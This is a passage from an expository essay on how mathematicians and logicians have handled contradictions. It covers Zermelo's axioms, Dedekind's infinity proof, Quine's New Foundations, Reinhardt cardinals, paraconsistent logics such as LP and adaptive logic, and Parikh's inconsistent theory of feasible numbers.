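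Zermelo started from the existing theory and looked for axioms strong enough to keep whatever was valuable in it, so the fit between the axioms and the old theorems may not be evidence that Cantor had been careful. Still, the search could have failed. If the proofs of the main theorems had depended on a set like V, no consistent axioms would have saved them. They did not depend on one because of their subject matter. Cantor came to sets from a problem about trigonometric series, which involved particular collections of points on a line, and analysts had no occasion to form the set of all sets.

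Zermelo's axioms were slightly too weak for parts of Cantor's theory of infinite sizes. They provide the set of natural numbers, the set of its subsets, the set of that set's subsets and so on, but they do not imply that all these sets together form a set, and those parts of the theory need collections like this. In 1922 Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem proposed the axiom of replacement, under which replacing each member of a set with some object yields another set. It is now one of the axioms of ZFC.

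### Dedekind's proof that an infinite set exists

Dedekind's derivation of arithmetic began with a proof that was later rejected. He called a set infinite if it can be paired off one to one with only a part of itself, as the natural numbers can with the even numbers. He then had to prove that such a set exists, because without one, as the Open Logic Project's textbook (2025) explains, his attempt to base arithmetic on the laws of thought cannot begin.

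Dedekind's example of an infinite set was the totality S of everything that can be an object of his thought. For each s in S, let φ(s) be the thought that s can be an object of his thought. Different objects give different thoughts, so φ pairs S off with a collection of thoughts. These thoughts can also be objects of his thought, so they belong to S. But they are not all of S, because Dedekind could think about himself and he was not a thought. S therefore has the same size as a proper part of itself, so it is infinite.

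Boucher (2000), in *Dedekind's Proof*, calls the argument "quite remarkable" but notes that it has a poor reputation. An obvious complaint is that a mathematical theorem should not depend on facts about minds. The worse problem is that S cannot be a set if, as Dedekind assumed, every set can be an object of thought. Each subset of S would then belong to S, so S would have at least as many members as subsets, and Cantor had proved that no set does. One could reply that some sets cannot be objects of thought, but then it is unclear what S contains, and Dedekind's proof needs S to be definite.

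Zermelo made Dedekind's conclusion that an infinite set exists an axiom. His axiom of infinity says that there is a set that contains the empty set and, for each member x, also contains the set whose only member is x. The rest of Dedekind's work could start from this axiom. Given any infinite set, with its mapping φ and an object e that is not a value of φ, Dedekind picked out the natural numbers much as Frege did, with e as the first number and φ(x) as the one after x. This step only selects from a given set, so the axiom of separation allows it. But Dedekind could no longer claim to have derived arithmetic from the laws of thought alone. He hesitated for years to reissue his book because of the doubts about its foundations, as he said in the preface to the third edition in 1911.

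### The universal set and the number two

Mathematicians also had to give up several sets that seem reasonable, including the universal set. They had to give up the complement of a set, meaning everything outside it, because a set and its complement together would make up the universal set.

Frege and Russell had defined the number 2 as the set of all pairs, and Zermelo's theory has no such set either. If it did, another of its axioms would give a set containing the members of all the pairs. Everything belongs to some pair, so this would be the universal set again. The same argument excludes all their other numbers except zero. In 1923 John von Neumann proposed the definition that is now standard, in which each number is the set of the numbers before it, so that 2 = {0, 1}. Calculations did not change, because they depend only on which sets can be matched member for member, and von Neumann's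 2 has two members.

### Whether Cantor ever held the unrestricted principle

All this assumes that the early set theorists believed in unrestricted comprehension. Frege was committed to something equivalent, and Dedekind treated any collection of things as another thing. Cantor's position is less clear, and the evidence concerns his ordinal numbers.

Ordinals number the positions in a sequence that may continue past every finite position. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite ordinals, followed by ω + 1 and so on. The length of such a sequence is the first ordinal larger than all those that number its positions. Suppose that all the ordinals form a set. In order, they make up such a sequence, so its length is an ordinal, δ, that is larger than every ordinal in the set. But the set contains all the ordinals, including δ, so δ is larger than itself.

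This is the Burali-Forti paradox, named after Cesare Burali-Forti, who published a version of it in 1897. He took the contradiction to show that two ordinals can differ without either being larger, not that set theory was inconsistent. Cantor proved the same year that one of them is always larger, and he blamed the assumption that all the ordinals form a set. In letters to Dedekind in 1899, he called a multiplicity inconsistent if a contradiction follows from supposing that all its members exist together as one thing, and he counted only consistent multiplicities as sets. His examples of inconsistent multiplicities included the ordinals and the totality of everything thinkable, which is the set that Dedekind had used in his proof.

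Criste (2016), in *Paradoxes of Early Set Theory*, argues that these concepts should make us reassess the early paradoxes. If Cantor never accepted that every condition determines a set, his theory never contained the contradiction, and the "naive set theory" of the textbooks was other people's theory. Cantor's defenders can also cite his writings of 1883, where he defined a set as a many that can be thought of as one and discussed an absolute infinity beyond all his infinite numbers. But the same definition mentions a law that unites the members into a whole, which sounds much like a condition that determines a set. Historians disagree about whether Cantor already knew in 1883 that the ordinals do not form a set, or discovered it in the 1890s.

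The letters seem to settle what Cantor thought by 1899, but his distinction gave no way to recognise an inconsistent multiplicity except by deriving a contradiction from it. He conceded that nobody could prove even finite multiplicities consistent, and he accepted their consistency as an axiom. He also used the inconsistent multiplicity of all ordinals in an attempted proof that every infinite set has one of his infinite numbers as its size. If a set had no such number, he argued, all the ordinals would fit inside it, so it would be inconsistent too. Zermelo objected to this step, and his 1904 proof avoids it by using the axiom of choice. Cantor's 1891 proof is safe whichever reading of Cantor is right, because it uses no collection larger than the set of all subsets of a given set.

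### Quine's New Foundations

In 1937 the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed New Foundations (NF), a theory that keeps the universal set and the set of all pairs. Russell had avoided his paradox by sorting objects into levels and letting a set contain only objects from the level just below. Quine dropped the levels but kept a test based on them. A condition determines a set if one can number its variables so that wherever "x ∈ y" occurs, y's number is one higher than x's, and wherever "x = y" occurs, the numbers are equal. The condition "x = x" passes, so there is a universal set, but "x ∉ x" fails because x would need a number one higher than its own.

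Cantor's D also fails the test, because x and f(x) must have the same number for f to be a set, while "x ∉ f(x)" requires different numbers. NF therefore cannot prove that every set has more subsets than members. It proves instead that every set has more subsets than *one-member* subsets. For the universal set, this means there are more objects than one-member sets, although each object seems to be the member of exactly one.

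For decades nobody knew whether these oddities concealed a contradiction, and there were reasons to worry. Quine extended NF in his book *Mathematical Logic* (1940), and two years later J. Barkley Rosser derived the Burali-Forti paradox from the extended system. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that the axiom of choice is false in NF, so anyone who had added that axiom to NF in the previous sixteen years would have been using an inconsistent theory. Specker's result also implies that the universe of NF is infinite, because the axiom of choice is true in any finite universe. NF therefore proves that an infinite set exists, which Dedekind had tried to prove and Zermelo had to assume. *A direct proof of Infinity in NF-0* (2026) gives a more direct argument, with a version for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

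In 2010, Randall Holmes announced a proof that NF is consistent. Holmes (2015), in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*, constructs a model of a set theory without choice. He had shown earlier that if this theory is consistent, so is NF. The construction was so intricate that other mathematicians had trouble checking it. Wilshaw (2024), in *New Foundations is consistent*, checked a version of it in Lean, confirming that NF is consistent if ZFC is.

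In November 2026, proving NF consistent turned out to require much less than ZFC. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), an online contributor used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find an informal proof that NF can be interpreted in NFU with an axiom of infinity, a weaker relative of NF that allows objects that are not sets. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then turned the argument into a Lean proof. An interpretation translates every theorem of one theory into a theorem of another, so a contradiction in NF would produce one in NFU with infinity. That theory is consistent if a simple version of Russell's theory of levels is, and Russell's theory in this form is weaker than Zermelo's axioms of 1908. NF is therefore consistent if Zermelo's set theory, whose restrictions Quine wanted to avoid, is consistent.

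### Reinhardt's axiom

Set theorists also study axioms that go beyond ZFC by asserting that extremely large infinite sets exist. William Reinhardt proposed one of the strongest in his 1967 doctoral dissertation. He posited a mapping j from the universe of sets to itself that moves at least one set, and for which whatever is true of x is also true of j(x). Kenneth Kunen refuted Reinhardt's axiom in 1971, using the axiom of choice.

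In outline, Kunen's argument starts with κ, the smallest ordinal that j moves. Since j moves κ upwards and keeps ordinals in order, κ is not a value of j. Let λ be the limit of the sequence κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Applying j shifts this sequence along by one step, which does not change its limit, so j(λ) = λ.

1. By the axiom of choice, there is a function F that assigns an ordinal below λ to every countably infinite set of ordinals below λ, with a special property. If X is any set of ordinals below λ that is as large as λ, then F already takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of X.
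2. Since j preserves truths and j(λ) = λ, the function j(F) has the same property.
3. Let X be the set of all values j(α) for α below λ. It is as large as λ, so j(F) takes the value κ on some countably infinite subset s of X.
4. Every member of s is a value of j, and because s is countable, s = j(t) for some set t.
5. Hence κ = j(F)(j(t)) = j(F(t)), so κ is a value of j after all, which is a contradiction.

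Only line 1 uses the axiom of choice. *Reinhardt Cardinals and Eventually Dominating Functions* (2025) notes that it was still unknown in May 2025 whether Reinhardt's axiom also contradicts ZF, which lacks the axiom of choice. Set theorists have built a substantial theory on Reinhardt's axiom and on even stronger ones. For example, Mohammd's *Contributions to the Theory of Large Cardinals Beyond Choice* characterises some of these axioms and determines the consistency strength of several related theories.

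*Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF* (McCallum, 2026) presents a proof that the contradiction arises without choice. The proof concerns a mapping like j that acts only on the sets up to V_{λ+3}, a level slightly above λ. If the proof is correct, it eliminates almost all the axioms that are possible only without choice. It would not rule out a similar mapping on V_{λ+2}, one level lower. Farmer Schlutzenberg had shown that such a mapping is consistent with ZF if a well-studied axiom called I₀ is consistent with ZFC, so an argument that excluded this mapping too would refute I₀. McCallum therefore has to explain why the argument needs the extra level, as an anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft requested. Caution is reasonable because McCallum announced a similar result in *The choiceless cardinals are inconsistent* (2017) and later withdrew it.

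A contradiction in Reinhardt's axiom would do more damage than Russell's did to Cantor's work. Cantor's theorems survived because their proofs never needed the faulty principle. Many theorems about Reinhardt's axiom have the form "if the mapping it describes exists, then …". They would remain true, but only because no such mapping exists, and theorems with the opposite conclusions would be equally true.

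## Logics in which a contradiction does not prove everything

Zermelo removed the contradiction from set theory by changing its assumptions. Another option is to keep the assumptions and change the logic, so that a theory can contain a contradiction without proving everything. Two Russians, Nicolai Vasiliev and Ivan Orlov, designed early versions of such logics, called paraconsistent, before 1930, but hardly anyone noticed. Sustained work began with the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski in 1948. There is a much stronger case that people can use these logics to reason reliably from contradictory assumptions now than that the logics explain how people did so in the past.

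### The Logic of Paradox

A simple way to block explosion is to let a statement be both true and false. Florencio Asenjo proposed this in his 1954 doctoral thesis, and *The logic of paradox* (Priest, 1979) presented the system that philosophers now call LP. Every statement in LP has one of three values: t (true only), f (false only) or b (both true and false).

"Not" swaps t and f but leaves b unchanged, because if A is both true and false, so is not-A. From lowest to highest, the values are f, b and t. "A and B" has the lower of the values of A and B, and "A or B" has the higher. "If A then B" means the same as "not-A or B".

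| A | B | not-A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

A statement holds if it is at least true, meaning its value is t or b. An argument is valid if no assignment of values makes all its premises hold and its conclusion fail.

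Explosion is invalid in LP because, when A is b and B is f, as in the sixth row, A and not-A both hold but B does not. The same row shows where the four-line argument for explosion fails. The step from A to "A or B" works, since "A or B" has the value b. The last step, disjunctive syllogism, is invalid because "A or B" and not-A both hold but B does not. Modus ponens, the rule that derives B from A and "if A then B", is also invalid in LP, because "if A then B" has the value b in this row too.

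LP rejects some inferences that standard logic accepts. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) notes that the two logics nevertheless have exactly the same logical truths, the statements that hold under every assignment. These include the law of non-contradiction, "not (A and not-A)", although it is false as well as true when A is b. In the talk *The Logic of Paradox as a substructural logic*, Restall (2026) described a proof system with the familiar rules for each connective, in which LP and standard logic differ only by a rule about how proofs fit together.

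The lost inferences matter in everyday reasoning. If the keys are in the coat or in the car, and they are not in the coat, LP does not let us conclude that they are in the car, only that either they are in the car or they both are and are not in the coat. Mathematicians who use paraconsistent logic also get results of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when McKubre-Jordens and Weber reworked Archimedes' method for finding areas, they could prove only that either the standard result or a contradiction holds. Even someone who finds the contradiction incredible would need disjunctive syllogism, the inference that fails in the keys example, to rule it out and keep the standard result.

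A premise stating that A is not contradictory would help, but LP cannot express one. When A has the value b, every statement built from A alone also has the value b and therefore cannot fail. *A note on the expressive completeness of LP* (Omori and Weber, 2026) reconsiders this limitation using definitions that avoid negation. Logicians who follow da Costa instead add a symbol that marks statements as consistent, and allow explosion and disjunctive syllogism for marked statements. Adding a symbol for inconsistency to LP has a similar effect and, according to *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, produces a logic called LFI1, which also has a conditional that obeys modus ponens. These symbols are useful when people know which statements are contradictory. If the contradiction is hidden, somebody may mark the contradictory statement as consistent, and then everything follows.

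### Tolerating contradictions and believing them

Priest believes that some contradictions are true, a view called dialetheism. The standard example is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then things are as it states, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it states, so it is true. Priest accepts both conclusions.

A person can use a paraconsistent logic without believing that any contradiction is true. The logician Nuel Belnap interpreted the truth values as a record of what people have told a computer. If one clerk enters that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another enters the opposite, the value b records that the computer has received both reports, and nobody concludes that the patient both is and is not allergic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an author who believes every claim in their carefully researched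 book but also believes that the book must contain a mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet it seems reasonable to hold them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Belnap and Alan Anderson, the founders of relevant logic, thought explosion was invalid but did not think that any contradiction is true.

The calculus, Newtonian gravitation and early set theory give little support to dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, because mathematicians and physicists found consistent theories that preserve most of the results. The paradoxes of truth are better evidence for it. Even there, the view is hard to develop, since a dialetheist may also have to allow contradictions in the definitions of truth, validity and proof. Weber (2024), in *True, Untrue, Valid, Invalid, Provable, Unprovable*, tries this and reports "very significant technical challenges", but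 argues that there are good philosophical reasons to face them.

### Curry's paradox

The American logician Haskell Curry showed in 1942 that blocking explosion, as every paraconsistent logic does, is not enough to make unrestricted comprehension safe. Let P be any statement, such as "every number is prime". By comprehension, there is a set C of all x such that if x is a member of itself, then P. The derivation of P, which Akama and Miyamoto (2008) set out in much the same form, has five lines.

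1. C ∈ C if and only if (if C ∈ C, then P). This is comprehension, applied to C itself.
2. If C ∈ C, then (if C ∈ C, then P). This is half of line 1.
3. If C ∈ C, then P. This follows from line 2 by contraction.
4. C ∈ C. This follows from line 3 and the other half of line 1.
5. P. This follows from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.

Every number is therefore prime, and the same argument proves any other statement. Changing the rules for negation cannot help, because the argument never uses the word "not". The philosopher Peter Geach wrote in 1955 that "a queer sort of negation" cannot solve the problem and that the rules for "if" have to change (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox*, 2017).

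Contraction is the rule that derives "if A, then B" from "if A, then (if A, then B)". It lets someone use an assumption twice but count it once. Logicians who reject it distinguish between what follows from one use of an assumption and what follows from two. The distinction is obvious with money. If paying a pound means that paying another pound gets you a coffee, it does not follow that one pound gets you a coffee. The distinction is less obvious with truth, since a true statement stays true however often it is used, and this makes contraction hard to give up.

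LP instead avoids the paradox with a conditional that obeys contraction but not modus ponens, so the argument stops after line 3. If C ∈ C has the value b and P has the value f, both sides of line 1 have the value b, and P does not follow. Some recent philosophers, including David Ripley and Jc Beall, defend giving up modus ponens for this reason. But proofs use modus ponens constantly, and not much set theory can be proved in plain LP without it.

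Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn showed in 1979 that keeping modus ponens as a rule requires giving up a law that looks just like it, "if A, and if A then B, then B". When A is C ∈ C and B is P, "if A then B" becomes "if C ∈ C, then P", which is equivalent to C ∈ C by line 1. The law then reduces to "if C ∈ C and C ∈ C, then P". This is line 3 again, and lines 4 and 5 follow.

### Set theory and arithmetic in relevant logic

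Relevant logics have a conditional that obeys modus ponens even when there are contradictions. In standard logic, "if the moon is cheese, then 2 is even" is true just because 2 is even. Relevant logicians require the two halves of a conditional to be related. Explosion then fails too, because a contradiction about sets is unrelated to the safe load of a bridge. The best-known relevant logic, R, includes contraction, so Curry's paradox makes unrestricted comprehension trivial in it. Set theorists who want to keep unrestricted comprehension need a weaker logic.

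In 1989 the logician Ross Brady proved that unrestricted comprehension does not make every statement provable in a weak relevant logic. He did so by constructing an interpretation in which all the theory's axioms hold but some statement does not. The theory still proves that Russell's set both is and is not a member of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the result could revive Frege's project of deriving mathematics from logic. But Brady's proof uses ordinary set theory and standard logic, so it does little to reassure anyone who distrusts those.

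A theory can also be non-trivial and still too weak to be useful. Zach Weber's papers of 2010 and 2012 show that set theory with unrestricted comprehension can recover a good deal. His proof of Cantor's theorem matters most, because it means there are still infinite sets of different sizes. It was not obvious that the theorem would survive, because Cantor's argument refutes a supposition by deriving a contradiction from it, and in a theory that allows some contradictions, one needs a special reason to count this one as a refutation. Weber also proved the axiom of choice and disproved Cantor's continuum hypothesis, which standard set theory can neither prove nor disprove.

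These theorems give less information than the standard ones, because some statements in Weber's theory are provably both true and false. For example, Cantor's theorem implies that the universal set has more subsets than members, although all its subsets are among its members. In a consistent theory, proving a statement rules out a proof of its negation, but in Weber's theory one would have to check separately whether the negation is also provable.

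In 1976 Meyer combined the usual axioms for the natural numbers with the logic R and called the result R#. His proof that R# cannot prove 0 = 1 has no counterpart in standard logic. It interprets R# using only two numbers, so that counting goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. An equation between two even numbers or two odd numbers, such as 0 = 2, is then both true and false, while an equation between an even and an odd number, such as 0 = 1, is only false. All the axioms hold under this interpretation, provided that "if" has a suitable three-valued table that is stricter than LP's. The rules never lead from statements that hold to one that does not, so R# cannot prove 0 = 1. Longer cycles exclude other false equations. For example, a cycle of three excludes 2 + 2 = 6, because 4 and 6 leave different remainders when divided by 3.

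These arguments are elementary because each cycle contains finitely many numbers. They show that even if R# contained a contradiction, the contradiction could not produce a wrong sum. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem. A contradiction in R# need not lead to 0 = 1, so showing that 0 = 1 is unprovable does not show that R# is consistent.

Meyer hoped that R# contained every theorem of standard arithmetic. This would have meant that standard arithmetic was consistent, because an inconsistent standard arithmetic would prove 0 = 1, which R# does not. But in 1992 Meyer and Harvey Friedman found a theorem of standard arithmetic, about the remainders of square numbers, that R# cannot prove. The guarantee against wrong sums therefore covers only part of the arithmetic that mathematicians use.

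### Reasoning from consistent subsets

Changing the logic is unnecessary if one applies standard logic only to premises that do not conflict. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a way to do this in 1970. Take the premises p, not-p and q. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of premises to which one cannot add another premise without a contradiction. Here there are two:

- {p, q}
- {not-p, q}

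If a theory consists of the statements p, not-p and q, where q is unrelated to p, its largest consistent subsets are {p, q} and {not-p, q}. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from both subsets, and so accepts q but neither p nor not-p. A bolder reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one of them, which includes p, not-p and q. Neither can derive every statement, because no subset contains both p and not-p.

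A bold reasoner, who accepts whatever follows from any consistent subset of the premises, has to avoid combining conclusions. De Souza, Costa-Leite and Dias (2017), in *Paradeduction in Axiomatic Formal Systems*, give the premises "a and b", "if a then c" and "if b then not-c". Both c and not-c follow from consistent subsets, but "c and not-c" follows from none. Jaśkowski's logic of 1948 is similar. He imagined a discussion between speakers who are each consistent but disagree with one another. Each speaker's claims can stand as long as nobody joins them to another speaker's in one statement.

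A disadvantage of the cautious method is that its results depend on how people write their premises. Suppose somebody combines the premises p and q into the single premise "p and q" and keeps not-p as a separate premise. The maximal consistent subsets are now {p and q} and {not-p}, and q no longer follows from both, even though the premises contain the same information as before.

Treating all premises equally also ignores what people know about the reliability of their sources. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024), a revision of a 1992 paper, ranks premises by reliability. One starts with the most reliable premise and works down, keeping each premise that is consistent with those already kept. Suppose the best witness saw Ben at a party, a weaker witness reports that neither Ann nor Ben was there, and the weakest saw Ann. One rejects the second report because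 it conflicts with the first, then keeps the third because it conflicted only with the second. If some premises are tied, one tries every possible order of those premises and accepts only the conclusions that follow under every order.

The same idea is useful for databases. Suppose a company requires each staff number to have exactly one city, but its table has these two rows.

| Staff number | Name | Job | City |
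|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Okafor | engineer | Leeds |
| 17 | Okafor | engineer | York |

In 1999 the computer scientists Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki defined a repair as a version of the database that satisfies the rules and differs as little as possible from the original. Deleting either row repairs this table, so it has two repairs, which correspond to the maximal consistent subsets of its rows. An answer is certain if it holds in every repair. It is certain that Okafor is an engineer and works in Leeds or York. The question "Which city?" has no certain answer, though an ordinary query would return both cities.

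"Certain" here means only that the answer does not depend on which row is wrong. If Okafor has moved to Hull, both rows are wrong and so is "Leeds or York". The number of repairs grows quickly. If twenty staff numbers each have two conflicting rows, the table has 2²⁰ possible repairs, which is more than a million. But software can find the certain answers to many simple questions without listing the repairs.

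### Adaptive logic

To find maximal consistent subsets, one must be able to tell which sets are consistent, and by Church's theorem no algorithm can always do this. Adaptive logic, which Diderik Batens began developing in Ghent around 1980, postpones the question. It assumes that every statement is consistent until a proof shows otherwise. Some rules apply unconditionally. Others, including disjunctive syllogism, apply on the condition that a particular statement is not contradictory, and the reasoner writes this condition next to the line. For example:

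1. not-s (premise)
2. s or t (premise)
3. q (premise)
4. not-q or r (premise)
5. p and s (premise)
6. t (from lines 1 and 2, if s is not contradictory)
7. r (from lines 3 and 4, if q is not contradictory)
8. s (from line 5)

Line 8 contradicts line 1, so the condition on line 6 fails and the reasoner strikes out t. Nothing contradicts q, so r stays. The reasoner can also derive p from line 5. The cautious subset method would not yield p, since one way to make these premises consistent is to drop line 5 altogether.

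Sometimes the premises show that at least one of several statements is contradictory, but not which one. Adaptive logics therefore include a strategy for deciding which conclusions to withdraw. Meheus (2003), in *Inconsistencies and the Dynamics of Science*, notes that in general no procedure can confirm that a conclusion will never have to be withdrawn. She argues that adaptive logics still give the best conclusions available to someone who has only partly understood the premises.

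This makes adaptive logic convenient for open contradictions, but it offers little protection against hidden ones. Until line 8, the reasoner accepts t just as someone using standard logic would. If the engineers in Turing's example had used adaptive logic, they would still have built the bridge unless they had derived the contradiction first. LP would have kept them from using disjunctive syllogism from the start, including in the many calculations that involved no contradiction.

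### Whether past scientists used such a logic

Meheus argues that scientists who reasoned from inconsistent premises were using a paraconsistent logic without realising it. Her best example is Rudolf Clausius, one of the founders of thermodynamics. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that no heat engine can be more efficient than a reversible one. His proof assumed that heat is a substance that cannot be created or destroyed, but by the 1840s experiments suggested that heat and work can be converted into each other. Clausius used both accounts, although they conflict, to look for a new proof of Carnot's theorem.

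Clausius, by his own account, found two proofs of Carnot's theorem. Each supposed that some engine is more efficient than a reversible one and derived a contradiction. He rejected one proof and in 1850 published the other, which other scientists accepted. Meheus explains that the contradiction in the rejected proof followed from the premises alone, so it was no evidence against the supposition. In the published proof, the contradiction arose only with the help of the supposition. An adaptive logic can distinguish the two proofs, but standard logic cannot, because it lets anything follow from inconsistent premises, including the opposite of Carnot's theorem.

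Meheus also argues that common sense was not enough. It would stop a physicist from accepting absurd conclusions, but the greater danger is a plausible conclusion that follows only because the premises contradict each other. According to Meheus, Clausius could not simply have worked with consistent subsets of the premises either. He eventually concluded that an engine converts part of the heat into work and transfers the rest to a colder body, which follows only from combining the conflicting accounts.

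The example shows that Clausius distinguished good proofs from bad ones in a way that standard logic does not. It is weaker evidence that he was using a different logic. Someone who sees that the premises already contradict each other can recognise that the contradiction does not come from the supposition, and this judgement about evidence requires no change to the rules of inference. Logicians can probably design a consequence relation to match almost any consistent habit of accepting and rejecting proofs, but the match alone does not show that anyone reasoned with that relation. Norton's physicists, for example, chose between conflicting forces by what they knew about the universe.

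Scientists left no sign that they had a paraconsistent logic in mind, and some evidence suggests they did not. At a physics conference in 1911, Henri Poincaré complained that speakers were defending the same theory with both classical mechanics and hypotheses that contradicted classical mechanics. He warned that with two contradictory premises "there is no proposition that cannot be easily demonstrated". Meheus replies that what scientists do is better evidence than what they say about logic. But Frege's written rules were those of standard logic, so only his choice of proofs kept him from deriving every statement.

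Curry's paradox makes it harder to explain mathematicians' success with inconsistent set theory by the logic they used. Even if their logic blocked explosion, they could still have proved everything from unrestricted comprehension as long as it kept contraction and modus ponens. They would also have had to avoid one of those rules, decades before Curry gave anyone a reason to. A much simpler explanation is that their proofs did not use sets like the one in Curry's paradox.

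Paraconsistent logic is more useful as advice. The introduction to *Paraconsistency* points out that telling people with contradictory beliefs that they are committed to believing everything rarely helps a debate. They already know that something is wrong and need to know what they can still rely on. If they know where the conflict is, they can use adaptive logic or a database repair to find out with little disruption, because standard reasoning continues everywhere else. Neither method determines which of two conflicting statements is true. It was evidence that eventually led Clausius to give up the idea that heat is a substance, because it favoured the view that heat is a kind of motion.

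## Contradictions that only long proofs reach

Paraconsistent logics change the rules of inference so that a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh described an inconsistent theory of arithmetic that keeps the standard rules, including explosion, and proved that sufficiently short proofs in it are reliable.

### Feasible numbers

Parikh (1971), in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*, began with a remark of the Swiss logician Paul Bernays. Raising one number to the power of another leads in a few steps to numbers such as 67^(257^729), whose decimal digits nobody could ever write out. Parikh's theory marks off the numbers within reach with a new predicate F, for "feasible". It has all the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, lists the additional ones. Apart from one about equality, they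 are:

- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
- If x and y are feasible, so are x + y and xy.
- Every number smaller than a feasible number is feasible.
- θ is not feasible, where θ is an expression for some fixed, enormous number.

θ can be a tower of twos, meaning 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. A tower of four twos equals 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. *On Feasible Numbers* (Sazonov, 1995) gives a tower of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ twos for Parikh's theory.

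The theory is inconsistent. Since 0 is feasible, so is 1, and therefore so is 2. After θ such steps, one reaches "θ is feasible", which contradicts the last axiom. But nobody could carry out θ steps. Mathematical induction would give a short proof that every number is feasible, so Parikh did not allow the feasibility predicate F in induction, as Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*.

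Now take a proof in this theory whose conclusion B is purely arithmetical, so that it does not contain F. Parikh's theorem is that ordinary arithmetic already proves B, as long as θ is large enough compared with three features of the proof:

- k is the number of times the proof uses the logical axiom "if t has property A, then something has property A" for a property A that involves F (take k to be at least 1).
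- r is the number of quantifiers ("every" and "some") in those properties.
- n is the number of times the proof uses the special axioms about F.

Let T be a tower of r 2s with ½k(k + 1) on top. The condition is

θ > 2^(nT).

For the theory without the axiom about sums and products, θ > nT is enough. (Carbone writes the first bound as e₂(e₂(½k(k + 1), r)·n, 1) and defines e₂ with the height of the tower first. In this formula the height has to come second, because only then does the bound agree with what Sazonov derives from Parikh's theorem.)

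For a proof with k = 2, r = 1 and n = 10, the top of the tower is 3, so T = 2³ = 8 and nT = 80. Its conclusion is safe if θ is greater than 2⁸⁰, which is about 10²⁴. With Sazonov's θ, the safe range covers every proof anyone could write. According to *Infinity and Continuum in the Alternative Set Theory* (2023), a proof of a contradiction would contain at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the number of electrons in the universe.

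### Why short proofs are safe

Parikh's proof uses a method developed by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann to remove the quantifiers from the statements about F, which leaves statements about particular numbers. The rest is easiest to follow if we set aside the axiom about sums and products. Each use of the second axiom is then a single step, such as "if 57 is feasible, so is 58". There are θ such steps between 0 and θ, so a proof that uses fewer than θ of them must leave one out. Suppose it never uses the step from c to c + 1.

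If we replace "feasible" with "at most c" throughout the proof, all the special axioms it uses become true statements of ordinary arithmetic. The number 0 is at most c, θ is not, and the only false step is the one the proof leaves out. The result is an ordinary proof of the same conclusion B, because B doesn't mention feasibility.

Removing quantifiers makes a proof longer, and nT limits the number of steps in the resulting proof. If the theory allows products, a single step can lead from x to x², so θ has to be exponentially larger.

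Each short proof therefore stays within a consistent fragment of the theory, but no single value of c works for all short proofs. In the calculus and in Frege's arithmetic, by contrast, one fragment was enough for a whole body of results.

Some truths are even easier to prove in the inconsistent theory than in ordinary arithmetic. Suppose we want to show that some large number t is less than θ. If t is feasible and θ is not, then t < θ, because otherwise θ would be feasible too. This argument is correct and requires no calculation with θ. Carbone points out that one cannot simply extract an ordinary proof from a short proof like this. The ordinary proof has to establish that θ is greater than c, which follows immediately from the last axiom of the inconsistent theory.

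### Shorter routes to the contradiction

Counting upwards is the slowest way to prove that a large number is feasible. Squaring is faster, since 2, 4, 16 and 256 are feasible after three multiplications. Using lemmas is faster still:

1. If x is feasible, so is x². (This uses the axiom about products.)
2. If x is feasible, so is x⁴. (Apply line 1 twice.)
3. If x is feasible, so is x¹⁶. (Apply line 2 twice.)

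Carbone shows that m rounds of this prove that 2^(2^(2^m)) is feasible in at most 10m + 7 lines, using the axiom about products only once. Ten rounds take at most 107 lines and prove the feasibility of a number with too many digits to fit in the universe.

A construction by the logician Robert Solovay is much faster still. It uses lemmas about lemmas, with nested quantifiers, and needs a number of lines proportional to m to prove that a tower of m 2s is feasible. If Parikh had made θ a tower of only a thousand 2s, the theory would have had a contradiction of manageable length. Sazonov (2013) confirms in *Ultrafinitism* that this version is contradictory.

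Whether such a proof is short depends on how one measures it. In 1995 Sazonov examined a similar proof about a tower of a thousand 2s and found that one of its formulas would have more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols if written out in full. The proof fits on a page only because it uses abbreviations. Sazonov proposed restricting abbreviations and forbidding proofs that go through lemmas. Under these rules one can safely assume that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ itself is not feasible, which is closer to what people mean by "feasible". However, mathematicians would have to give up lemmas, which they use constantly.

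Parikh's theorem covers every proof below the bound, so even a determined search would find no contradiction there. It doesn't cover proofs beyond the bound, and a few well-chosen lemmas can take a proof past it in surprisingly few lines. This matters most when a reasoner has a particular goal. Mathematicians exploring an inconsistent theory may prove many theorems without coming near a contradiction. But a program that searches for any valid proof of B will accept one that goes through a contradiction, since B follows from a contradiction in a few lines.

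Parikh could calculate a safe proof length because he had put the contradiction into the theory himself and knew where it was. People who use a theory with a hidden contradiction do not have such a number. Russell's contradiction takes six lines to prove in Frege's system, so its length cannot explain why nobody found it for nine years.

### Heaps and small numbers

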